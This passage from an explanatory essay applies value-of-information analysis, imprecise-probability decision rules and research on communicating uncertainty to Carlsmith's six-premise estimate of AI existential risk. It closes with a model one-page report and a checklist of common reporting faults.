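This holds only if the payoffs are fixed. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50 units in the low-risk case and 150 in the high-risk case. The mean risk is 5% and the two losses average 100 units, which multiply to 5 units. The expected loss is actually 7 units, because a catastrophe is more likely in the case where it does more damage.

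### Learning before acting

The spread matters once the government can learn more before it chooses. Suppose the risk is again 1% or 9% with equal chance, and the harm would cause a loss of 100 in either case. Acting now costs 3 and doing nothing loses 5 on average, so without more information the government should act. If a study revealed the risk first, the government would do nothing at 1%, losing 1 on average, and would act at 9%, paying 3. Its average loss would then be 2 instead of 3, so the study is worth up to 1. If the government already knew that the risk was 5%, the study would be worth nothing.

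The study's value also depends on the cost of prevention. At a cost of 0.5 the government should act even if the risk is 1%, and at a cost of 10 it should do nothing even if the risk is 9%, so in both cases it has no reason to pay for the study. The study is worth most, 2 units, when prevention costs 5 and the two options have the same expected cost.

Waiting for a study's results is risky if the catastrophe could happen before they arrive. In this example, acting now is better than waiting if more than about a fifth of the risk falls within that period, even when the study is free.

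### The value of knowing one component

Analysts call the gain from learning one input exactly its expected value of partial perfect information. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define it as the expected loss from the best choice today, minus the average loss if the decision-maker could learn the input and then choose. For component *i*,

value = min E[loss] − E[min E[loss | *p*ᵢ]],

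where each "min" picks the option with the smallest expected loss, and the outer average runs over the possible values of *p*ᵢ. The result is an upper limit on the worth of any study that informs only that component.

The next table applies the formula to the worked example, with independent components, a loss of 100 and three possible costs of prevention.

| Premise | Share of variance by itself | Value if prevention costs 3 | Value if it costs 5 | Value if it costs 8 |
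|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 36% | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| P5 | 36% | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| P4 | 10% | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| P1 | 3% | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| P2 | 1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P6 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

P4 explains a tenth of the variance, but learning its true value is worth nothing when prevention costs 3. Even if P4 were 0.40, the bottom of its range, the risk would be 3.2% and the government should still act.

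The values in a column aren't additive. At a cost of 8, learning P3 or P5 alone is worth 0.06 units, but learning both is worth 0.49. This is because a high value for only one of them barely lifts the risk above 8%, while high values for both can lift it to 15.7%.

In this table, no premise is worth more to learn than one with a larger variance share, because all the ranges are symmetrical. With lopsided ranges, the order can reverse. Suppose learning component A would put the risk at either 3.5% or 6.5%, with equal chance. Learning component B would put it at 2% with a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise at 5.3%. A explains more than twice as much of the variance as B. But if prevention costs 3 units, the government should act whatever it learns about A, so learning A is worth nothing. Learning B is worth 0.1 units, because it might show that prevention isn't worth its cost.

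According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, an input's information value depends on how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the result and how uncertain the decision is. A variance share does not account for the decision's uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues describe one case where the two measures agree, in which the task is to publish a single estimate and the penalty is the squared error. Someone whose only job is to report the most accurate risk figure can therefore rank the premises by variance share.

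*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes Switzerland's choice among three sites for storing nuclear waste underground. The choice depended partly on the estimated probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors could change that probability substantially without changing which site was best. Others affected it less but were more likely to change the choice, so further analysis should concentrate on those.

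Suppose a government has already decided to spend money on AI safety and only has to choose between two programmes at the same price. One would cut P3 by 20% and the other would cut P5 by 30%. Because the risk is the product of the six premises' probabilities, the second programme reduces it more whatever those probabilities are. Knowing any of them exactly wouldn't help the government choose. It should instead check the 20% and 30% estimates, which aren't part of Carlsmith's chain.

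Perfect information is also rarely available. Under the previous section's illustrative guesses, two years of research could yield evidence equal to five direct cases for P3 and none for P5. Even if all five cases went against P3, the risk would fall only to 3.0%, so at a prevention cost of 3 the research would be worth almost nothing. At a cost of 5 it would be worth about 0.5 units, more than half the value of perfect information. Research on P5 would be worth nothing at either cost.

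### Choosing with a range

An assessor who gives only an interval has no mean to put into these formulas. With the interval of 0.13% to 32%, doing nothing has an expected loss of between 0.13 and 32 units, while full prevention costs 3. A half measure that cost 1.6 and halved the risk would have a total expected loss of between 1.7 and 17.5.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such choices. Three of them give different answers here.

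| Rule | How it works | Options it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | Choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad | Full prevention |
| Maximality | Reject an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range | All three |
| E-admissibility | Keep an option only if it is best for at least one probability in the range | Doing nothing, full prevention |

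Doing nothing is best if the risk is below 3%, and full prevention is best if it is above 3%. The half measure is never best. Maximality still allows it, because it beats doing nothing when the risk is high and beats full prevention when the risk is low. Troffaes points out that a random choice between other options can be better than an option that maximality allows. Here, a government that tossed a fair coin between doing nothing and full prevention would have an expected loss of 1.5 plus half the risk, which is always lower than the half measure's 1.6 plus half the risk. E-admissibility excludes the half measure because it is not best at any level of risk. If the only options are doing nothing and full prevention, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

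Neither rule determines what the government should do, though, and narrowing the interval may not help. With P3 and P5 both fixed at 0.40, the interval is still 2.0% to 10.4%, and both rules still allow either doing nothing or full prevention. An interval of 4% to 10% would be enough to determine the choice.

The worst-case rule gives an answer, but under it the government would pay for prevention at any price up to 32 units. The rule uses only the end of the range that is worst for each option, and that end may be the number the assessor found hardest to justify. It can also select an option that is not the best at any probability in the range. In Troffaes's example, a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and the rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 on either side, although at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher average payoff.

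### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities is acceptable, because such rules either allow someone to refuse a sure gain or have some other fault. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on P3, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if P3 is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if P3 is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The assessor knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and will learn nothing about P3 between the two offers. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. Someone with a single probability for P3 will always take at least one, since Bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%.

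If the probability ranges from 0.10 to 0.70, the average payoff of Bet A is between −$2.50 and $12.50, and that of Bet B is between −$7.50 and $7.50. Maximality and E-admissibility allow the assessor to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so end up with nothing instead of the $5 from taking both.

Elga rejects several repairs. The assessor could bet according to the midpoint of the range, but someone who objects to an exact probability should object equally to exact betting odds. The assessor could narrow the range after refusing Bet A, so that Bet B becomes attractive, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about P3. Or the assessor could plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. But once Bet A is gone, Bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

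Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich replied that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. An assessor who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will see that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too and get nothing. They should therefore accept Bet A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that his argument does not refute the worst-case rule, but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

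White's painted coin shows how that can happen. Suppose you win $15 if the coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. Before you see which sentence is face up, your probability for heads is 50% and the bet is worth $2.50. Seeing either sentence would widen your probability to a range of 0 to 1, and the worst-case rule would then make you refuse the bet. Knowing this, you should pay up to $2.50 not to look. A government that followed the rule might refuse a free study of P3 for the same reason.

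Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a decision rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every decision rule failed, a set of probabilities could still correctly describe what someone believes.

Policymakers can make mistakes by deciding on safety measures one at a time. One measure might be worthwhile only if AI systems are hard to control, and another only if they are easy to control. An agency with a wide range for P3 could reject each measure when it came up, even though adopting both would be better than adopting neither at every probability. Considering the measures together avoids this mistake under any of the three rules.

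### Higher stakes, wider ranges

The worst-case rule becomes less extreme if the assessor doesn't always use the widest range. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it plays a role in the decision. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill) applies this to the IPCC's confidence scale. The assessor gives several ranges, each inside the next, and is more confident in the wider ones. The stakes determine which range to use with a decision rule such as worst-case expected utility.

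For example, an assessor might have low confidence that P3 and P5 are both between 0.30 and 0.50. With the other premises at their central values, the risk is then between 2.9% and 8.0%. The assessor might have high confidence that the risk is within the full interval of 0.13% to 32%. If prevention costs 10 units and the loss would be 100, a decision-maker using the worst-case rule would reject prevention based on the narrow range and accept it based on the wide one.

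Ordinary expected utility can't make this distinction, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number never changes how it ranks the options. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Both offer a probable benefit and a small, imprecise chance of a bad outcome. They think it would be reasonable to be more cautious about the plant even if its payoffs were exactly 100,000 times those of the bus ride.

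One option is to give each probability in the range a numerical weight and average the resulting expected utilities. This is equivalent to using the mean probability to calculate expected utility, so it can't express any extra caution. Other rules use weights and allow for caution, but they require a numerical measure of how much more confidence one probability deserves than another. Hill's approach needs only a ranking, which is all that labels such as "medium confidence" provide.

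Published papers disagree about whether the IPCC could use such a model. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not use one coherently and that trying might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill defended the proposal in a 2025 reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*.

Because the stakes in AI catastrophe are extremely high, the approach will nearly always select the widest range and give the same answer as the plain worst-case rule. It is more useful for smaller decisions, such as whether to fund a particular study, where an agency could reasonably rely on the narrower range.

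### Should governments use these probabilities?

All of these rules assume that the numbers deserve some role in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny this for public policy, though they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They hold that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

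- Past cases can supply a frequency, as they do for car insurance, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent.
- A reliable theory can supply a probability, as physics helps to do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of technological progress and governance.
- A forecaster can offer a personal judgement, but without past cases or a theory behind it, Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a guess.

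They also point to the enormous spread of estimates in the 2022 tournament and don't think a good track record can show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. They suspect published estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce these estimates.

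The scoring argument is strongest for very small risks. If a forecaster kept saying 10% about events that happen 1% of the time, the error would be noticeable after about a hundred forecasts. But a record on other events wouldn't show that a forecaster's skill carries over to AI catastrophe, so the lack of comparable cases is the more serious objection. That objection doesn't apply equally to every component. Narayanan and Kapoor name the development of superintelligent AI and the loss of control over it as the central uncertainties. There is now considerable direct evidence about capabilities, which bears on P1, but P5 is as hard to justify as they say.

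They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They also place the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions.

One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that policies should do good if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible. In the worked example, full prevention at a cost of 3 units fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it is a waste if the risk is at the bottom of the range, and doing nothing fails the reader's test because it is a disaster if the risk is at the top.

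Price (2023) made a related argument the year before in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday. He argues that decision-makers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because "doing nothing" is one of the options and has its own risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price places the burden of proof on people who want to set a possible catastrophe aside, because ignoring a real threat would do much more harm than preparing for a false one.

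The two sides therefore place the burden of proof on each other, because each worries more about a different error. They could still agree on some measures without agreeing on a probability. A measure that removes the whole risk is worth its cost if the risk is greater than the cost divided by the loss. With a loss of 100 units, a measure that costs 0.1 units has a threshold of 0.1%. This is below the interval of 0.13% to 32%, so anyone who accepts the interval should support the measure. If the measure costs 40 units, the threshold is 40%, and nobody who accepts the interval should support it. Unreliable estimates are a problem for measures whose threshold falls inside the interval, and a sceptic who puts the risk close to zero won't accept the interval at all.

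Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a measure would change, which they can't learn from an overall probability of doom. Most estimates already assume that people will take some precautions, without saying which. If a measure costing 3 units removed only half of the risk, it would be worth buying only at a risk above 6%, so Carlsmith's 5.1% would no longer justify it. The government would need a second set of estimates, showing how far the measure would lower the probability of each premise.

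## Writing the report so that readers see what drives it

Most decision-makers will read a page or two about the estimate rather than run simulations or calculate the value of a study. The ranges, grades and variance shares will help them only if they understand those pages. The experiments below tested how people read such information. None used an AI risk estimate, but they bear on choices that anyone writing one up has to make.

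### Ranges and trust

Authors sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that tested whether this fear is justified. Some participants read, for example, that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others saw the same figure with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number.

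A fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, had similar results. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they didn't trust it significantly less. In the online experiments, the verbal statement may have lowered trust more because it gave people no idea how large the error could be.

These were measured facts, and readers may react differently to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when future COVID-19 deaths were given as a range instead of a single number. Reactions also vary between people. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence,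 while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers may also notice that an estimate has a range but not how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Each participant saw only one range, so an author with six ranges should put them side by side so that readers can compare their widths.

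### Likelihood words

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on a 2007 IPCC report and say what probabilities its authors meant. One group saw only the words, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group saw the official numerical range after each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

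Participants' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges 53% of the time when the text gave no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. A quarter of participants took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, to mean less than 70%. For "very unlikely", defined as below 10%, the median reading was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may explain part of the error. Still, an author who described Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate only as "very unlikely" could lead many readers to assume a much higher probability.

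*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reports that 27% of people read the phrases as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

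Even a reader who knew the official definitions would lose a lot of information. On the IPCC's scale, P1, P3, P4 and P5 would all be "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66%. P2 would be "likely" and P6 "very likely". Multiplying the ends of those ranges gives a product anywhere from 0.7% to 19%.

Budescu and colleagues also recommend adjusting the width of each range to the state of the evidence. In their experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges. These participants were trying to state what the text meant and could repeat the numbers in front of them, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that width made no difference.

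### Labels for the quality of evidence

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, tested the kind of label that GRADE produces. They showed American adults a graphic about how much eye protection reduces the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19. In the first experiment, with 949 people, the graphic described the evidence as either high or low quality (or certainty). The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label.

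On a seven-point scale, average trust in the second experiment was 4.7 with the "high" label, 4.5 with no label and 4.1 with the "low" label. The first two did not differ significantly, so people treated unlabelled evidence much like good evidence. An author who grades P1 to P5 but leaves P6 blank, because the criteria hardly apply to it, may therefore make the worst-supported premise look well supported.

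People who saw the "low" label also thought eye protection was less effective, although the graphic showed the same percentages. Readers of an AI risk estimate might likewise take a low grade for P5 as a reason to lower its probability. The author should state beside the grades that weak evidence can make an estimate too high or too low.

*Informed decisions about public health and social measures* maintains that being open about how certain the evidence is does not undermine public trust. Schneider and colleagues' results are evidence against that as a general rule. But trusting weak evidence less is reasonable, and hiding the grade would only preserve trust that the evidence doesn't justify.

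### Likelihood and confidence

Professional analysts don't always keep likelihood separate from confidence. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) reviews US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments for policymakers. A 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained the difference between the two terms, but its main findings used "confidence" 19 times to convey how likely a statement was, and never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement. Of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, only 16 expressed any probability in numbers.

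This was a review of documents, so it reveals confusion among writers and not necessarily among readers. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, later tested readers directly. They gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, such as a proposed raid to rescue hostages who might not be in the building. Each scenario stated four things separately:

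- the probability, for example 60% or 75% that the hostages were there
- how much reliable evidence the analysts had
- how far the analysts disagreed
- whether more investigation could substantially change their assessment

Each of the four factors affected some of the officials' judgements. The last mattered most when they considered whether to wait. When the analysts largely agreed, the officials' support for delay averaged 5.2 out of 7 if more investigation could change the assessment, and 4.3 if it was unlikely to.

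In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in three ways, corresponding to the last three items. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across questions. So even people without training can distinguish these ideas when the author does. However, each scenario contained only one probability, while a reader of Carlsmith's chain has to follow six.

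### Whether readers can find the main driver

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers of a multiplied estimate can identify the component that matters most. The closest evidence comes from *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), in which nurses and shift planners read forecasts that showed uncertainty as a shaded band. When they were asked to find the most and least uncertain days, they tended to choose the days when the band was highest or lowest instead of comparing its width. Brief on-screen explanations did not solve the problem, although earlier studies had found that people understood such charts without help.

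Someone who read Carlsmith's table in the same way would pick out P6, which has the highest probability, or P3 and P5, which have the lowest. P3 and P5 happen to be the main sources of uncertainty, but the same reader would still choose P5 if its range were only 0.35 to 0.45. Until someone tests this directly, authors should assume that readers won't identify the main source of uncertainty themselves, and should name it in a sentence.

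### A one-page report of the worked example

The page could begin: "P3 and P5 account for most of the uncertainty in this estimate. Research over the next two years can bear directly on P3 but not on P5." The table would follow, with central values from Carlsmith (2021) and everything else illustrative. The last column gives the typical change, up or down, in each premise's probability.

| Premise | Central value | Range | Evidence score (of 16) | Share of variance | Research over two years | Typical movement |
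|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: APS systems are feasible | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 12 | 3% | Tests on longer and more varied tasks | 6 points |
| P2: strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 10 | 1% | Survey of the systems companies deploy | 2 points |
| P3: safe versions are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 6 | 36% | Tests for faulty objectives after training | 11 points |
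| P4: over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 4 | 10% | Study of harmful incidents | 4 points |
| P5: humanity loses power permanently | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 2 | 36% | No direct evidence available | 0 points |
| P6: this is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 1 | 0.2% | New arguments only | Not estimated |

Four notes would go underneath:

- Mean: 5.1%, or 6.1% if P3 and P5 always rise and fall together.
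- Interval: the middle 90% of simulated values run from about 1% to 12%. Setting all six premises to the lowest or highest ends of their ranges gives 0.13% or 32%.
- Structure: the 5.1% covers only this route to catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.5% when at least one premise is false, the total is 6.6%.
- Date: the central values are from 2021. P1 is now well above 0.65, and the later premises need revising too.

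### What each column adds

Readers can use the column of central values to check the multiplication and substitute their own numbers. Otherwise, they could only accept or reject the 5.1%.

The ranges separate premises with the same central value, such as P1 and P4, which would otherwise look equally settled.

The evidence scores matter most for P6. Without its score of 1, it would look like the best-established premise in the chain.

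It is hard to judge the variance shares by eye. P4's range is almost as wide as P3's, 0.50 compared with 0.60, yet P4 explains only about a quarter as much of the variance. A reader without this column would probably overrate P4. (The shares add up to 87% because the rest comes from interactions between premises.)

The last two columns break the tie between P3 and P5. Without those columns, a funder might split a two-year research budget equally between P3 and P5. The zero for P5 needs the explanation beside it so that readers don't mistake it for a sign of good evidence.

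The notes add information that the rows can't show. The mean is the figure to use when comparing expected costs. The interval shows that the risk could be more than twice the mean. The note on structure keeps readers from mistaking the risk from one route for all of AI risk.

Nobody has tested this format. An author could show it to ten colleagues, leaving out the last three columns for half of them, and ask everyone which premise they would study first and why. Ten people are too few to prove that the format works, but the author could probably tell from their reasons if a column was confusing.

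### Faults to look for in other reports

Readers can spot some common faults without redoing the analysis.

| Fault | Visible sign | Effect in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| A median presented as the probability | The headline is below the product of the components' means | 4.2% instead of 5.1% |
| Ranges of equal width on every component | The same "±20%" or "±10 points" in every row | With ±20%, each premise moves the product from 4.1% to 6.2% |
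| One confidence label for the whole chain | A label beside the total and none beside the components | "Low confidence" covers evidence scores from 1 to 12 |
| Expert spread reported as individual uncertainty | The two ends of a range come from different people | A range of 0.3% to 15.7% could come from two groups who are each sure of their answer |
| No term for other paths | A headline about "AI risk" exactly equals the product of the listed steps | 5.1% instead of, for example, 6.6% |

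A headline estimate below the product of the means doesn't prove the first fault, because the mean itself would be 4.2% if P3 and P5 always moved in opposite directions. The reader should check which average the author used and whether the text mentions any link between components.

*The economic burden of brucellosis in Western Iran* has the second fault. It varies each of three types of cost by 20% in a tornado chart and takes a longer bar to mean that uncertainty about that cost matters more. Because the costs add up to the total, the longest bar belongs to the largest cost, however accurate its estimate is. If the inputs were multiplied instead, all the bars would be the same length. Varying inputs by a fixed percentage can also produce impossible values, since raising P6 by 20% gives a probability of 1.14.

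A confidence label can be ambiguous even when it describes only one claim. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant the claim was 90% likely, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed with it. When one label is given for a chain of premises, readers also can't tell which premises it describes.

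The search for Osama bin Laden shows how a spread of expert opinion can mislead. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates ranging from 30% to 95% for the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that decision-makers should instead get one estimate, averaged across the plausible values, and a statement of how much new information might change it.

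An average alone would have hidden why the experts disagreed, though. Obama asked why the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% while the agency's Michael Morell said 60%. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A report on a divided panel should therefore give the average, each expert's estimate and range, and the reasons for the largest differences.

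If a report has no term for other paths to catastrophe, readers can add their own. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false would get a total of 9.9%, nearly double the published figure.
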